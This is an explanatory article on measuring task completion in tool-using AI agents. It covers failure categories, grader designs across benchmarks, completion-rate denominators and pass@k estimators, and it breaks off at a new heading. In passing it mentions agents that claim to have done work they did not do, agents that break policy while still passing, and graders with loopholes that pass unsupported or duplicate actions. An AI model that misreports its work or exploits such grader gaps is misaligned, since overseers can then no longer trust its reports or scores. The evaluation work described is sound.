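# Measuring task completion in tool-using AI agents, and reporting tool-use failures separately

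## Agents, tools and the places where a task can fail

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. The tools might search a database, edit a file, operate a website or send an email. Developers use these agents to fix software, handle customer requests and do research. To test an agent, they give it a set of tasks and count how many it completes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes agent evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools in a feedback loop of many turns to solve complex problems, such as debugging software.

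The usual result of such a test is a completion rate, which is the number of completed runs divided by the number of runs that count, where a run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Users mostly care whether the job got done, so it makes sense to publish this rate, but it doesn't explain why runs failed. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who see a combined benchmark score shift slightly and cannot explain why. This is the practical reason to report tool-use failures separately from reasoning failures.

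### The agent loop

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a language model coupled with a harness. The model interprets language, plans and proposes actions. The harness is the software around the model that offers it tools, runs its calls and returns the results. To pass the survey's functional test for an agent, a system must perceive its surroundings, keep track of the task, choose an action, carry it out and adapt to the result. A chatbot answering a single question fails this test, as does a fixed script, which runs the same steps whatever happens.

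*How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model only emits a structured request, and the surrounding code, or harness, performs the operation. The harness first sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The harness runs any calls, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call or something else stops it, such as a length limit. The model receives each tool's description and the result of each call, but not the code in between.

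One consequence is that a score belongs to the pair. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the point that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. (The same guide uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out tasks and collects scores. Here "harness" always means the part that turns a model into an agent.)

### A duplicate charge

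*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) uses the example of a customer who has paid twice, where charge C2 is a duplicate of charge C1. The agent must refund C2 and then send the customer a notification that includes the refund number. A successful run could consist of the four calls below. The tool names, times, customer number and order number are illustrative.

| Tool name | Arguments | Returned result |
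|---|---|---|
| `list_charges` | customer: K17 | C1: $49.99 at 10:02; C2: $49.99 at 10:03 |
| `read_charge` | charge: C2 | order: 881, same as C1; refundable: yes |
| `refund_charge` | charge: C2; amount: 49.99 | status: applied; refund_id: R42 |
| `notify_customer` | customer: K17; refund_id: R42 | status: sent |

Each row is one pass through the loop. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, the harness passes them to the payment or messaging service, and the model reads the result as text. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the company's format, in which each call also has an identifier that the result repeats, so that each result can be matched to its call. A result may also be flagged as an error.

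The payment records and the outbox are the environment, which is the set of files, databases, websites or applications that the agent's tools read and change. In a test, this is normally a simulated copy. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including messages, tool calls, tool results and final state. When the run ends, a grader (which may be a script, another language model or a person) decides whether the agent completed the task. For this task, a script could check that the records hold exactly one refund, on C2, for $49.99, and that the outbox holds a message containing R42. The agent's closing statement is weak evidence of completion. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, and the grader should check whether a reservation exists in the database.

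### Five sources of a failed score

Suppose the grader marks the refund run as failed. The cause may lie with the agent, and there are three other places to look.

An infrastructure failure breaks a run for reasons outside the agent's control. For example, the container (the isolated software environment where the run takes place) crashes after the first call, or the model's provider rate-limits the run, and the refund is never made. An evaluator who scores this run as zero blames the agent for a failure it didn't cause. Lin and colleagues leave such runs unscored in their main analysis and separately report the share of planned runs that received a score. These failures also tend to come in groups. Anthropic warns that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together, so failures that look like repeated evidence against an agent can have a single cause.

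In a tool fault, a tool breaks or returns wrong data although the agent called it correctly. For example, the agent asks for the charges of customer K17, and the payment service returns an empty list, with no error, because its index is out of date. The agent's loop keeps running, unlike when a container crashes, so the agent can still try another lookup or report the problem. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents against misbehaving tools, sorts faults by how visible they are to the agent. A timeout or a refused permission gives the agent a clear sign of failure, while stale data, a wrong answer or an empty result without an error does not. By *AgentCheck*'s standard, the agent should treat an empty result as missing information rather than as proof that nothing is there. An agent that tells the customer "you were charged only once" fails that standard, even though the fault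 began in the tool.

A tool-use failure occurs when the agent picks the wrong tool, calls it wrongly, omits a needed call or misreads the result, and the task fails because of that mistake. In the example, the refund goes through and returns the refund number, R42, but the agent puts the charge number, C2, in the notification instead. Mistakes count only if they cause the task to fail, because agents often correct them. According to Anthropic, Claude will retry two or three times when a call lacks a required argument. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed runs, therefore bases its label on the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover.

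The error flag alone does not distinguish tool faults from tool-use failures. In Anthropic's documentation, the same flag marks a weather service that is down and a call that lacks the location. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, also uses one flag for invalid input, service failures and violations of business rules. Some classification schemes also group the two together. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, has a single "execution failure" category for timeouts, rate limits, denied permissions and invalid input. To determine which side was at fault, an evaluator has to read the text of the error and the call that produced it. A wrong call that the service accepts raises no flag.

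In a reasoning failure, the agent makes valid tool calls and reads the results correctly, but its plan, inference or decision is wrong. For example, the agent sees that charges C1 and C2 both belong to order 881, infers from the double charge that the order must have failed, and refunds both. Better tool descriptions or stricter argument checks would not have helped, because every call had the right form and carried the value the agent meant to send.

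Finally, a grading error occurs when the agent did the task but the grader failed to recognise it. For example, a script might search the outbox for the exact phrase "refund number R42" and reject a message that reads "your refund (R42)". Real cases are less obvious. Lin and colleagues checked their own evaluator and found that it rejected four valid trajectories in which the agent had established the needed facts by another route. The code mishandled dates, and they fixed it before the final evaluation. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a set of electrical engineering tasks, had a more serious error, a mistake in the grader's physics. The reference solver meant to check the grader was derived from the same function, so the two agreed. The mistake was found only because three independent agents gave the physically correct answer and were all marked as failing. The benchmark's designers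 now treat a failure shared by every agent as a likely defect in the task or the grader until someone has ruled that out.

### The wrong charge number

The definitions above don't settle at least one ordinary case. Suppose the agent refunds C1 instead of C2. It uses the right tool, a real charge number and the right amount, so the payment service accepts the call and returns a refund number. The grader checks for a refund on C2 and marks the run as failed.

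The agent could have made this error in two ways. It may have worked out that C2 was the duplicate and then carelessly put the wrong number into the call. Or it may have reasoned that the earlier of two charges must be the mistaken one, and then requested the refund it intended. The call and its result are the same either way. Lin and colleagues recorded a similar case in a task about submitting a bibliography. The agent had gathered all the required evidence, and a tool had supplied the identifier `cites_filtered_v3`, but the agent submitted `cset_filtered_61`. The researchers caution that a trajectory shows what information was available and what the agent did, but does not establish what the model relied on internally.

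Published schemes draw the line between tool-use failures and reasoning errors in different places. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, counts the right tool with wrong parameters as a tool-use failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for builders, lists incorrect arguments, and even the choice of a wrong tool, as symptoms of a reasoning error. A run with wrong parameters would therefore count as a tool-use failure under the first scheme and a reasoning error under the second. Barke and colleagues classify a call as an invalid invocation only if the tool or its runtime explicitly reports that the call is malformed. A refund on C1 produces no such report, so it would have to go under another heading, perhaps misinterpretation of tool output.

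Evaluators need a rule for separating tool-use failures from reasoning failures, and they have to set it before they count anything. One workable rule classifies a failure by what the agent wrote before the call. If the agent named C2 as the duplicate and then sent C1, the failure belongs to tool use. If it read both records correctly and argued for C1, the failure belongs to reasoning. If it argued for C1 because it had swapped the two times in the list, it misread a result, which also counts as a tool-use failure. If the agent wrote nothing, the cause is undetermined, and a report should probably have a column for such cases.

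A failure can also have more than one cause. Suppose the refund service processes the refund on C2 but times out before it returns R42. The agent sees an error and calls again, and the customer is refunded twice. The tool failed first, but the agent could have checked the charge before repeating the call. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lets a reviewer assign one primary cause and any number of contributing causes. Barke and colleagues give each failed run a single label, which here would be based on the second call because the timeout was still recoverable.

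### How a task of many steps differs from a question

A question with one answer is simple to test because the evaluator only has to compare the model's response with the right answer. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) likens this to examining an engine, and evaluating an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

Part of the difference is that actions change the environment. Unlike a wrong answer, a wrong refund moves money and alters the records from which a second attempt starts. For this reason, Anthropic advises starting every run from a clean environment, and Lin and colleagues never automatically retry an action that changes the environment, although they do retry failed connections.

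Errors also carry forward. If the agent refunds C1, the service returns a valid refund number for the wrong refund, and the agent may then notify the customer correctly even though the task has failed. If each of 30 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.98, and the agent never repairs a slip, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. Real agents do repair slips, which makes the first visible error a poor guide to the cause of a failure. In one trajectory that Barke and colleagues annotated, a web-browsing agent could not retrieve a PDF, and the coordinating agent recovered by passing the job to a file-reading agent. The run failed later, when the file-reading agent tried to open a file that did not exist, but an earlier dataset had listed the browsing agent as the cause.

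The agent can complete this task correctly in more than one way. It could find the duplicate through the order instead of the list of charges, or read C1 before C2, but it has to send the notification after the refund because the notification needs R42. Anthropic considers it too rigid to require a particular sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. An agent that reads only the record of C1 and then refunds C2 may well reach the correct final state, but Lin and colleagues consider that refund unsupported, because nothing the agent had looked up showed that C2 was a duplicate or still refundable.

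### From single calls to whole tasks, 2023 to 2026

Evaluation was slow to move from single responses to whole tasks. According to Anthropic, the main way to evaluate earlier language models was to grade one response to one prompt. Early tests of tool use often kept that form, giving the model a request and a set of functions and checking whether it wrote the right call. ToolLLM, from 2023, extended the range to more than 16,000 real programming interfaces. Tests of whole tasks began at about the same time, so the two approaches overlapped. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) lists the main steps: AgentBench covered several interactive environments, WebArena placed agents in realistic web tasks, and τ-bench, from 2024, added conversations with users and rules that the agent must follow. Function-calling tests then also expanded towards whole tasks. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard,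 which checks among other things whether a call has the correct structure, appeared at a 2025 conference with the subtitle "From tool use to agentic evaluation". *Agent-Reflex* (2026) says that its fourth version extends beyond the accuracy of single calls towards whole agent tasks, with separate scores for web use, memory and conversations of several turns. By 2026 Lin and colleagues were scoring, in tasks like the refund, what the agent had established before each action and whether later actions used the results of earlier ones.

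## How a grader decides that one attempt succeeded

A grader judges a run, usually as pass or fail, by checking the final state of the environment, the agent's answer or the trajectory. The choice of what to check matters because two runs can reach the same final state through very different steps.

In a shorter version of the refund run, the agent lists customer K17's charges and sees two of $49.99, one minute apart. It refunds one of them, C2, without opening either record, receives the refund number R42 and sends the customer a notification with that number. The refund is correct because C2 was a duplicate, but the agent never checked that. Some graders would pass this run and others would fail it.

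*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) borrows two terms from program specification that help in comparing graders. The postcondition is the change the task requires, here a refund on C2 and a message containing R42. The frame condition is that nothing else changes. Neither condition covers how the agent reached its decision.

### Comparing the final database

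Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it and calls tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The score for a run is

r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money each of two options would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the correct return of that bottle, and if its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

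Because the whole database has to match, this method checks that the agent made the required changes (the postcondition) and no others (the frame condition). A second refund would fail the run. The agent can look things up in any order, since reading a record doesn't change it. The drawback is that every task needs exactly one correct outcome. To meet this requirement, Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions after trial runs. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that agents rarely or never solved.

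They also acknowledge that a score of 1 may not be enough to show that an attempt succeeded. For example, an agent can break the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

A successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), offers more criteria. A task can use the database check, the check for required information, or assertions about the final state, such as whether a phone has service. It can also use statements about the conversation ("the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue") or a check that the expected tool calls appear in the trajectory. Each task uses some of these, and the telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state.

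Researchers don't agree on what counts as a pass in the shop and airline tasks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) requires both the database check and the communication check. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses only the final state, and reports that the main reward leaves out the additional checks in most tasks. An agent that makes the right change but doesn't tell the customer something it should could pass in one paper and fail in the other, so a τ²-bench score should come with a list of the checks used. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Keren and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the benchmark's three domains, but between 0.28 and 0.61 on harder tasks they generated for the same domains.

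### Running a test suite

Benchmarks for coding agents grade attempts by running tests, as in ordinary software development. SWE-bench gives the agent a code repository and a report of a problem, then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the patch and must now pass, while the second passed before and must still pass. These groups correspond roughly to a postcondition and a frame condition. Terminal-Bench gives the agent command-line tasks and runs tests on the final state of the machine.

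A test suite can accept many different solutions, which a comparison with one expected state cannot. But a patch can pass the suite and still break a function that no test covers. A test can also reject a sound patch because it requires a detail that the task never mentioned.

AppWorld applies the method to nine simulated everyday apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. Its tests compare the databases before and after the run. According to *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), the tests verify that all the expected changes happened and no unexpected ones did, while allowing several valid solutions. How well they catch unexpected changes depends on the individual assertions, and Abrich found tasks whose tests pass a run that sends the same payment request twice.

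Two other benchmarks address this gap by checking more of the environment. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the full state before and after the run, so the grader can detect changes to unrelated records. *OpenApps* (2025) criticises graders that check only that one modification is present, and awards a point only when the app's state matches the target on every condition.

### Matching an answer

Some tasks require the agent to find information rather than change something. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that each have one short answer. One asks how many patients a particular clinical trial on acne enrolled, according to a US government website, and the answer is 90. The agent is told how to format its answer. A program then compares this answer with the stored one and ignores small differences. Which differences it ignores depends on whether the answer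 is a number, a string or a list.

The comparison is fast and always gives the same answer the same verdict. Most of the work is in writing questions that have only one right answer. Two more people independently answered each GAIA question, and only 68% of the questions needed no changes. The researchers corrected or removed the rest.

Answer matching ignores both the environment and the trajectory. Mialon and colleagues list this as a limitation, explaining that many paths can lead to the right answer and they know of no simple way to grade them. They also found that GPT-4 answered some questions without the web browsing that human annotators had needed, mostly because it had memorised some of the facts. Such a run passes, but an evaluator learns little from it about tool use.

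### Asking a judge

Many tasks have no single correct end state or answer, so a person or a language model has to judge the result, with or without a rubric (a list of criteria).

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with those of the professional who did the job, and choose one of three ratings. The lowest rating means a reasonable client would not accept the work. The middle rating means the work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and the highest means it is also better overall. The completion rate, which the paper calls the automation rate, is the share of projects that receive either of the top two ratings.

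The researchers had tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They therefore ask evaluators to judge the work as a whole, and report that evaluators agree more than 94% of the time. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects.

Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, do use rubrics. Their 100 tasks ask for the spreadsheets, slides and reports that junior investment bankers produce, and experienced bankers wrote an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria for each. The score for a task t is

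Score_t = 100 × Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where pᵢ is 1 if the work meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ runs from 1 for something nice to have to 10 for something critical. An AI judge opens the files, runs code where necessary and decides on each criterion. It agreed with human bankers on 88.2% of decisions, compared with 84.6% agreement between bankers.

This formula measures how much of the work is right, not whether the job is complete. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, failed nearly half of the criteria. It met every critical criterion in only 2% of tasks, and bankers rated none of the models' work as ready to send. To get a pass rate, Lau and colleagues had to choose a threshold, and they set it to match work that bankers thought needed light edits at most. GPT-5.4 passed 16% of tasks at that threshold.

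### Checking records and side effects

ThinkingBox, a system from Microsoft, combines several of these methods. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used it to build 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. After each run, the system collects the side effects, meaning what the run changed, and applies the checks for that task. The verdict on task x and trajectory ρ is

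V(x, ρ) = c₁(s_T, e, ρ) × c₂(s_T, e, ρ) × … × c_m(s_T, e, ρ)

where s_T is the final state, e is the set of side effects and each check c returns 0 or 1. Multiplying the checks means that a single failure fails the run, so the formula gives no credit for being nearly right.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The simulated guest gives the booking reference and the exact preference only if the agent asks. By the end, the agent must have added the request to the booking and closed the support ticket with the right resolution. A program compares a fingerprint of the resulting database with that of the expected one. A language model then checks only whether the agent told the guest that the request depends on availability. An agent fails if it says it has added the request but leaves the field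 empty.

The database check in this example works much like τ-bench's, but a task can also include checks on particular side effects and on the wording of the response. Only 30 of the 507 tasks check the response, so the grade for most tasks depends on the database records.

Anthropic and ThinkingBox's designers both avoid requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls. Microsoft points out that in the quiet-room task, such a requirement would fail an agent that skips looking up the customer's profile, even though the task doesn't need it. Li and colleagues went further and removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls. This keeps a grader from failing agents for skipping a lookup, whether the lookup was redundant or necessary.

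The tasks remain hard for current models. Over 20 runs of each task, Claude Opus 5 completed 66.50% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 58.31%.

### Partial credit

Pass-or-fail grading gives the same score to an agent that almost finished and one that never started. When a benchmark is so hard that most models score close to zero, this hides real differences between them.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a progress rate to measure how far an agent got. They divide a task into K subgoals and define progress at step t as

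r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

where f is 1 if the state sᵢ matches subgoal gₖ and 0 if it doesn't. One task is to put a clean egg in the microwave, and its subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. An agent that has only opened the fridge scores 0.25. For tasks where a program can compare the current state with the goal directly, f is a similarity between 0 and 1, and the sum over subgoals drops out.

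Because the formula takes a maximum, the progress rate never falls. The agent gets credit for the best point it reached, even if it later undid the work, so the measure is better suited to research on what models can do than to decisions about whether to trust them with payments. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) keeps the subgoals but has a language model judge them. It can also convert progress to pass or fail with a threshold. With a threshold of 1, only runs that meet every subgoal pass.

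A different formula comes from Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, whose tasks take place in a simulated software company. Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points, and the score is

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S_full

where S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent with three of four equal points scores 0.375, and the fourth point raises this to 1. The formula rewards progress but keeps half of the credit for finishing. Some checkpoints examine the environment, while others examine the trajectory, for example to see whether the agent visited a page.

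Small choices in these formulas can change the result considerably. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, divides each checkpoint into steps and reports four scores. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and the agent gets the only step right in the first and three of nine steps right in the second. The success rate is 0 because some steps are wrong. The share of fully correct checkpoints is 0.5. Averaging the fraction of correct steps in each checkpoint gives 0.67, while pooling all ten steps gives 0.4.

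AppWorld's two measures are stricter, and neither gives credit for part of a task. Each AppWorld scenario is a template that produces several tasks with different details, such as the colour and size of a shirt to buy. Chen and colleagues define the measures as follows:

- Task goal completion = tasks that pass all their tests / all tasks
- Scenario goal completion = scenarios in which every task passes / all scenarios

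Scenario completion measures consistency, because an agent that buys the right shirt in two versions of a task but the wrong one in the third gets no credit for the scenario. Chen and colleagues report 85.3% task completion and 70.6% scenario completion for GPT-5.5 on original AppWorld tasks. If each scenario had three tasks and failures were independent, scenario completion would be about 62% (0.853³), so the failures were probably concentrated in certain scenarios.

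### The refund run under each grader

The following illustrative criteria apply these methods to the run in which the agent refunded C2 without checking it. The expected final state has one refund of $49.99 on C2 and one message containing R42. The subgoals are to list the charges, read the record of C2, make the refund and notify the customer, and each also serves as a checkpoint worth one point. Under the rubric, a judge reads the trajectory and gives 10 points for the correct refund, 5 for the notification and 10 for establishing that C2 was a duplicate.

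| Grader | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final database, as in τ-bench | Payment records and messages | Pass |
| Test suite, as in AppWorld | Records before and after the run | Pass |
| Answer matching, as in GAIA | The refund number the agent reports | Pass |
| Judge of the finished work, as in Remote Labor Index | The refund and the notification | Pass |
| Records and side effects, as in ThinkingBox | Final records, changes and response | Pass |
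| Expected tool calls, an option in τ²-bench | Trajectory | Fail |
| Weighted rubric, with BankerToolBench's formula | Trajectory and result | 60 out of 100, with a critical criterion failed |
| Progress rate, as in AgentBoard | Subgoals reached | 0.75 |
| Checkpoints, as in TheAgentCompany | Environment and trajectory | 0.375, not complete |

The graders that check only the outcome all pass the run, because the missing lookup would not have changed the records. A test suite could detect the omission if the payment service logged lookups and someone wrote a test for that log. The graders that fail the run or reduce its score do so because someone decided in advance that reading C2 was part of the task. Lin and colleagues grade what an agent has established before it acts, so they would also reject this refund.

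Two checkpoint graders can also score the same run differently. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) adapts TheAgentCompany's method and adds "make-good" credit. If the final product is correct, the agent also gets the points for earlier checkpoints that logically lead to it, even when the trajectory lacks the expected evidence. Under that rule, the refund run could earn all four points. The rule makes sense for a spreadsheet, because an agent could hardly produce a correct one without reading the inputs, but less sense for a refund, where an agent can easily guess the right one of two charges.

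Requiring the call to `read_charge` would fail an agent that confirmed the duplicate charge by reading the order instead. A better criterion would be that something the agent had read showed that both charges belonged to one order. This is harder to program and may need a judge, whose errors the evaluator then has to measure.

The pass is a problem because the agent would have acted the same way if C2 had been a legitimate second purchase at the same price. The pass may still seem fair to a customer who has the money back.

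### When the right outcome is to do nothing

Suppose C1 and C2 do belong to different orders, and the customer has forgotten one of them. The agent should refund nothing and explain why. In Abrich's terms, the payment records now have a frame condition but no postcondition. An agent that does nothing satisfies that frame condition.

Several different runs could leave these records unchanged. The agent may have read both charges and correctly declined. It may also have refused without looking, reached its step limit, or tried to refund C2 with a malformed call that the service rejected. A grader that compares payment records passes all of these runs. A crashed container would also leave the records unchanged, which is another reason to separate infrastructure failures before grading. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation describes an adapter that reports these failures separately and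 never counts them as failed tasks.

The grader therefore needs positive evidence, and the obvious place to look is the agent's message. Searching the message for fixed words is unreliable because there are many ways to decline a refund. A language model could instead answer a narrow question, such as whether the agent explained that the charges belong to different orders. But the agent could have guessed that explanation, so the grader has to check the trajectory again to rule that out.

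Another solution is to design the task so that it ends in a change the grader can check. In an airline example from Yao and colleagues, the rules forbid the change that a passenger asks for, so the agent has to refuse and suggest cancelling and rebooking instead. If the passenger accepts, the grader can check the database's new state. Chen and colleagues design their infeasible tasks this way. In one, a simulated user asks the agent to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. The user supplies the right address once the agent reports the problem, and the tests check that the email went there. Under a stricter score, which also requires the agent to have asked all the necessary questions, the best agents completed 61.8% of the infeasible tasks.

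This works only when there is an acceptable alternative, and there is none when the customer is owed nothing. In that case, the evaluator can pair the task with one in which C2 really is a duplicate and give credit only if the agent passes both, as in scenario goal completion. An agent that always refunds the later charge, or always refuses to, will then fail one of the two tasks.

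## How attempts become a completion rate

An evaluator turns a grader's verdicts into a completion rate by dividing the number of completed runs by a total number of runs. Choosing that total is harder than counting the completed runs, because infrastructure failures leave some planned runs without a verdict.

The evaluator can divide by all planned runs or only by those that received a score. The two rates are related by the scored share:

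completed / planned = (completed / scored) × (scored / planned)

The choice of how to count unscored runs hardly matters when almost every run receives a score, but it can change which agent comes out ahead if one has many more unscored runs than the other.

### Two agents that swap places

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report both rates in *TerminalWorld*. They built command-line tasks from recordings that developers had shared of their terminal sessions, and tested agents on 200 they had checked by hand. They call an attempt an error if the testing software failed before the agent could start. Their "pass rate" divides by all 200 tasks, while their "resolved rate" leaves out the errors. The table compares two of their agents.

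| | OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminus-2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 200 | 200 |
| Errors before the agent started | 43 | 7 |
| Scored runs | 157 | 193 |
| Completed runs | 90 | 110 |
| Scored share | 78.5% | 96.5% |
| Completed / planned | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Completed / scored | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Terminus-2 with Gemini leads by ten points on the first rate. On the second, it trails by 0.3 points, which is too small a difference to support a ranking.

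Because some runs are missing, either agent could have the higher completion rate over all 200 tasks. OpenHands' rate would be 45.0% if it had failed all 43 of its missing runs and 66.5% if it had completed them all. Terminus-2's rate could be from 55.0% to 58.5%, which is entirely within OpenHands' range. A completion rate should therefore be reported with the share of runs that were scored.

Dividing by scored runs assumes that the missing runs would have gone like the others, which may well be wrong here. Chu and colleagues trace most of the extra errors to old versions of Linux, used in about 10% of the tasks, on which some of the agents' software could not be installed. Terminus-2 needs no installation inside the container, so it could attempt those tasks. The two resolved rates therefore cover different sets of tasks. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing agents only on tasks that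 all of them attempted. Chu and colleagues do this when comparing eight models by type of task, which leaves 179 of the 200 tasks.

There is also a case for counting a failed installation against the agent. A company with old servers needs to know whether the agent will run on them, so the rate over all planned runs is closer to what it needs. A researcher comparing the underlying models would rather leave failed installations out. Publishing the numbers of planned, scored and completed runs lets both calculate the rate they need.

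The best remedy is to repeat the lost runs. Chu and colleagues did this after fixing some installation scripts, and kept the most recent result for each task. An evaluator must repeat only the lost runs, because repeating ordinary failures as well would give the agent a second chance at tasks it failed.

### Timeouts and crashes

Evaluators usually count a timeout as a failure. Chu and colleagues do so when the agent works until the time limit without producing a correct answer. If a container takes too long to start, they record an error instead, because the agent never got to work.

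Timeouts count as failures because the time limit is part of the task and the agent decides how to spend its time. Excluding them would also reward stalling, since an agent that kept working on tasks it couldn't solve until time ran out would be scored mainly on the tasks it could solve. In the *TerminalWorld* results, MiniMax M2.7 had 13 timeouts, and excluding them would raise its completion rate from 50.8% to 54.4% of scored runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had two, and its rate would rise only from 64.8% to 65.4%.

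This rule can be unfair when a slow provider uses up the time, and it is debatable when the agent doesn't know the limit. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set limits of two to ten hours without telling the agents, and they acknowledge that this may affect how agents pace themselves. Their benchmark consists of 20 large software projects, such as rewriting Kubernetes in another programming language, and they estimate that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of harness and model five times on every task, and none completed more than 30% of its runs.

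To study why agents failed, Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed runs from part of the benchmark. They excluded 141 in which the harness or environment crashed before the agent did anything, and 79 that they could not confidently diagnose from the records. Timeouts made up 165 of the remaining 526, or 31%.

An evaluator can treat crashed runs as infrastructure failures and leave them out of the completion rate. But a run with an unclear cause still failed, and removing it would overstate the agent's completion rate. Desai and colleagues excluded both kinds of run for their study of causes, but they define their headline figure, the "resolved rate", simply as the fraction of runs that pass. *TerminalWorld* uses the same name for the rate without errors, so readers have to check the formula before comparing two resolved rates.

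### Failed calls that look like decisions

A failure in the middle of a run can be much harder to find in the records than a crash before the agent's first step. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) had language models manage four companies in a simulated supply chain, where each agent decides how many units to order in each period. When a call to a model failed, the software recorded an order of zero units and a rule violation. This happened in 22 of 288 decisions for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8 of 288 for GPT-6 Luna.

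The orders alone would not have revealed the problem, because both models often chose to order nothing. Even after Amar had fixed most of the failures, zero orders made up between 39% and 60% of their decisions. The violations were more misleading. In the second round, with failed calls logged separately, each model broke a rule only once.

The causes also differed. GPT-6 Luna had hit a limit of 20 requests per minute, which is an infrastructure failure. DeepSeek's answers had exceeded a cap of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Amar raised the cap to 12,000, but seven calls still failed because the model used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and never answered. Those seven look more like timeouts, and a completion benchmark could fairly count them against the agent. It is less clear whether the original 22 should count, since Amar had chosen a tight cap.

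Amar measured swings in orders rather than completed tasks, in a small pilot study. But the same mistake could easily occur in a completion rate. If the harness treats a failed model call as a reply without a tool call, the agent's loop ends, and the run looks to the grader as if the agent stopped early.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Language models can behave differently each time they attempt a task, so one run per task gives a noisy result. Repeated runs also let evaluators estimate pass@k, the probability that the agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k, the probability that it succeeds in all k.

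Suppose each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The evaluator doesn't know p and has only n recorded runs, of which c succeeded. Substituting c/n for p gives a biased result. For k = 2, the average value of (c/n)² over many experiments is p² + p(1 − p)/n, which is higher than p². This happens because squaring c/n is equivalent to drawing two runs from the record and allowing the same run to be drawn twice. A run drawn twice has the same result both times, so the estimate overstates the agent's consistency.

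The solution is to draw k different runs. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A choice contains only failures if all k runs come from the n − c that failed, and there are C(n − c, k) such choices. Every other choice contains at least one success, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Similarly, a choice contains only successes if all k runs come from the c that succeeded:

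pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both estimators are unbiased because any k different runs are a fair sample of k independent attempts, and averaging over every choice of k runs doesn't change the expected value. The method requires at least k runs of the task.

For example, suppose an agent attempts the refund task eight times and completes it six times, so that n = 8 and c = 6. For k = 2, there are C(8, 2) = 28 pairs of runs. One pair consists of the two failures, and C(6, 2) = 15 pairs consist of two successes. Therefore

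pass@2 = 1 − 1/28 = 0.964

pass^2 = 15/28 = 0.536

The completion rate is 0.75 in both cases. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because only two of the eight runs failed, so any three must include a success. The agent might still fail three new attempts in a row. The estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.357.

The useful measure depends on what happens to the failures. If a programmer can test several patches and keep one that works, pass@k describes the benefit of trying again. A shop that uses the agent for one customer after another can't try several refunds and keep one, so it should look at pass^k. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits pass^k to the τ-bench paper.

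### Averaging over tasks

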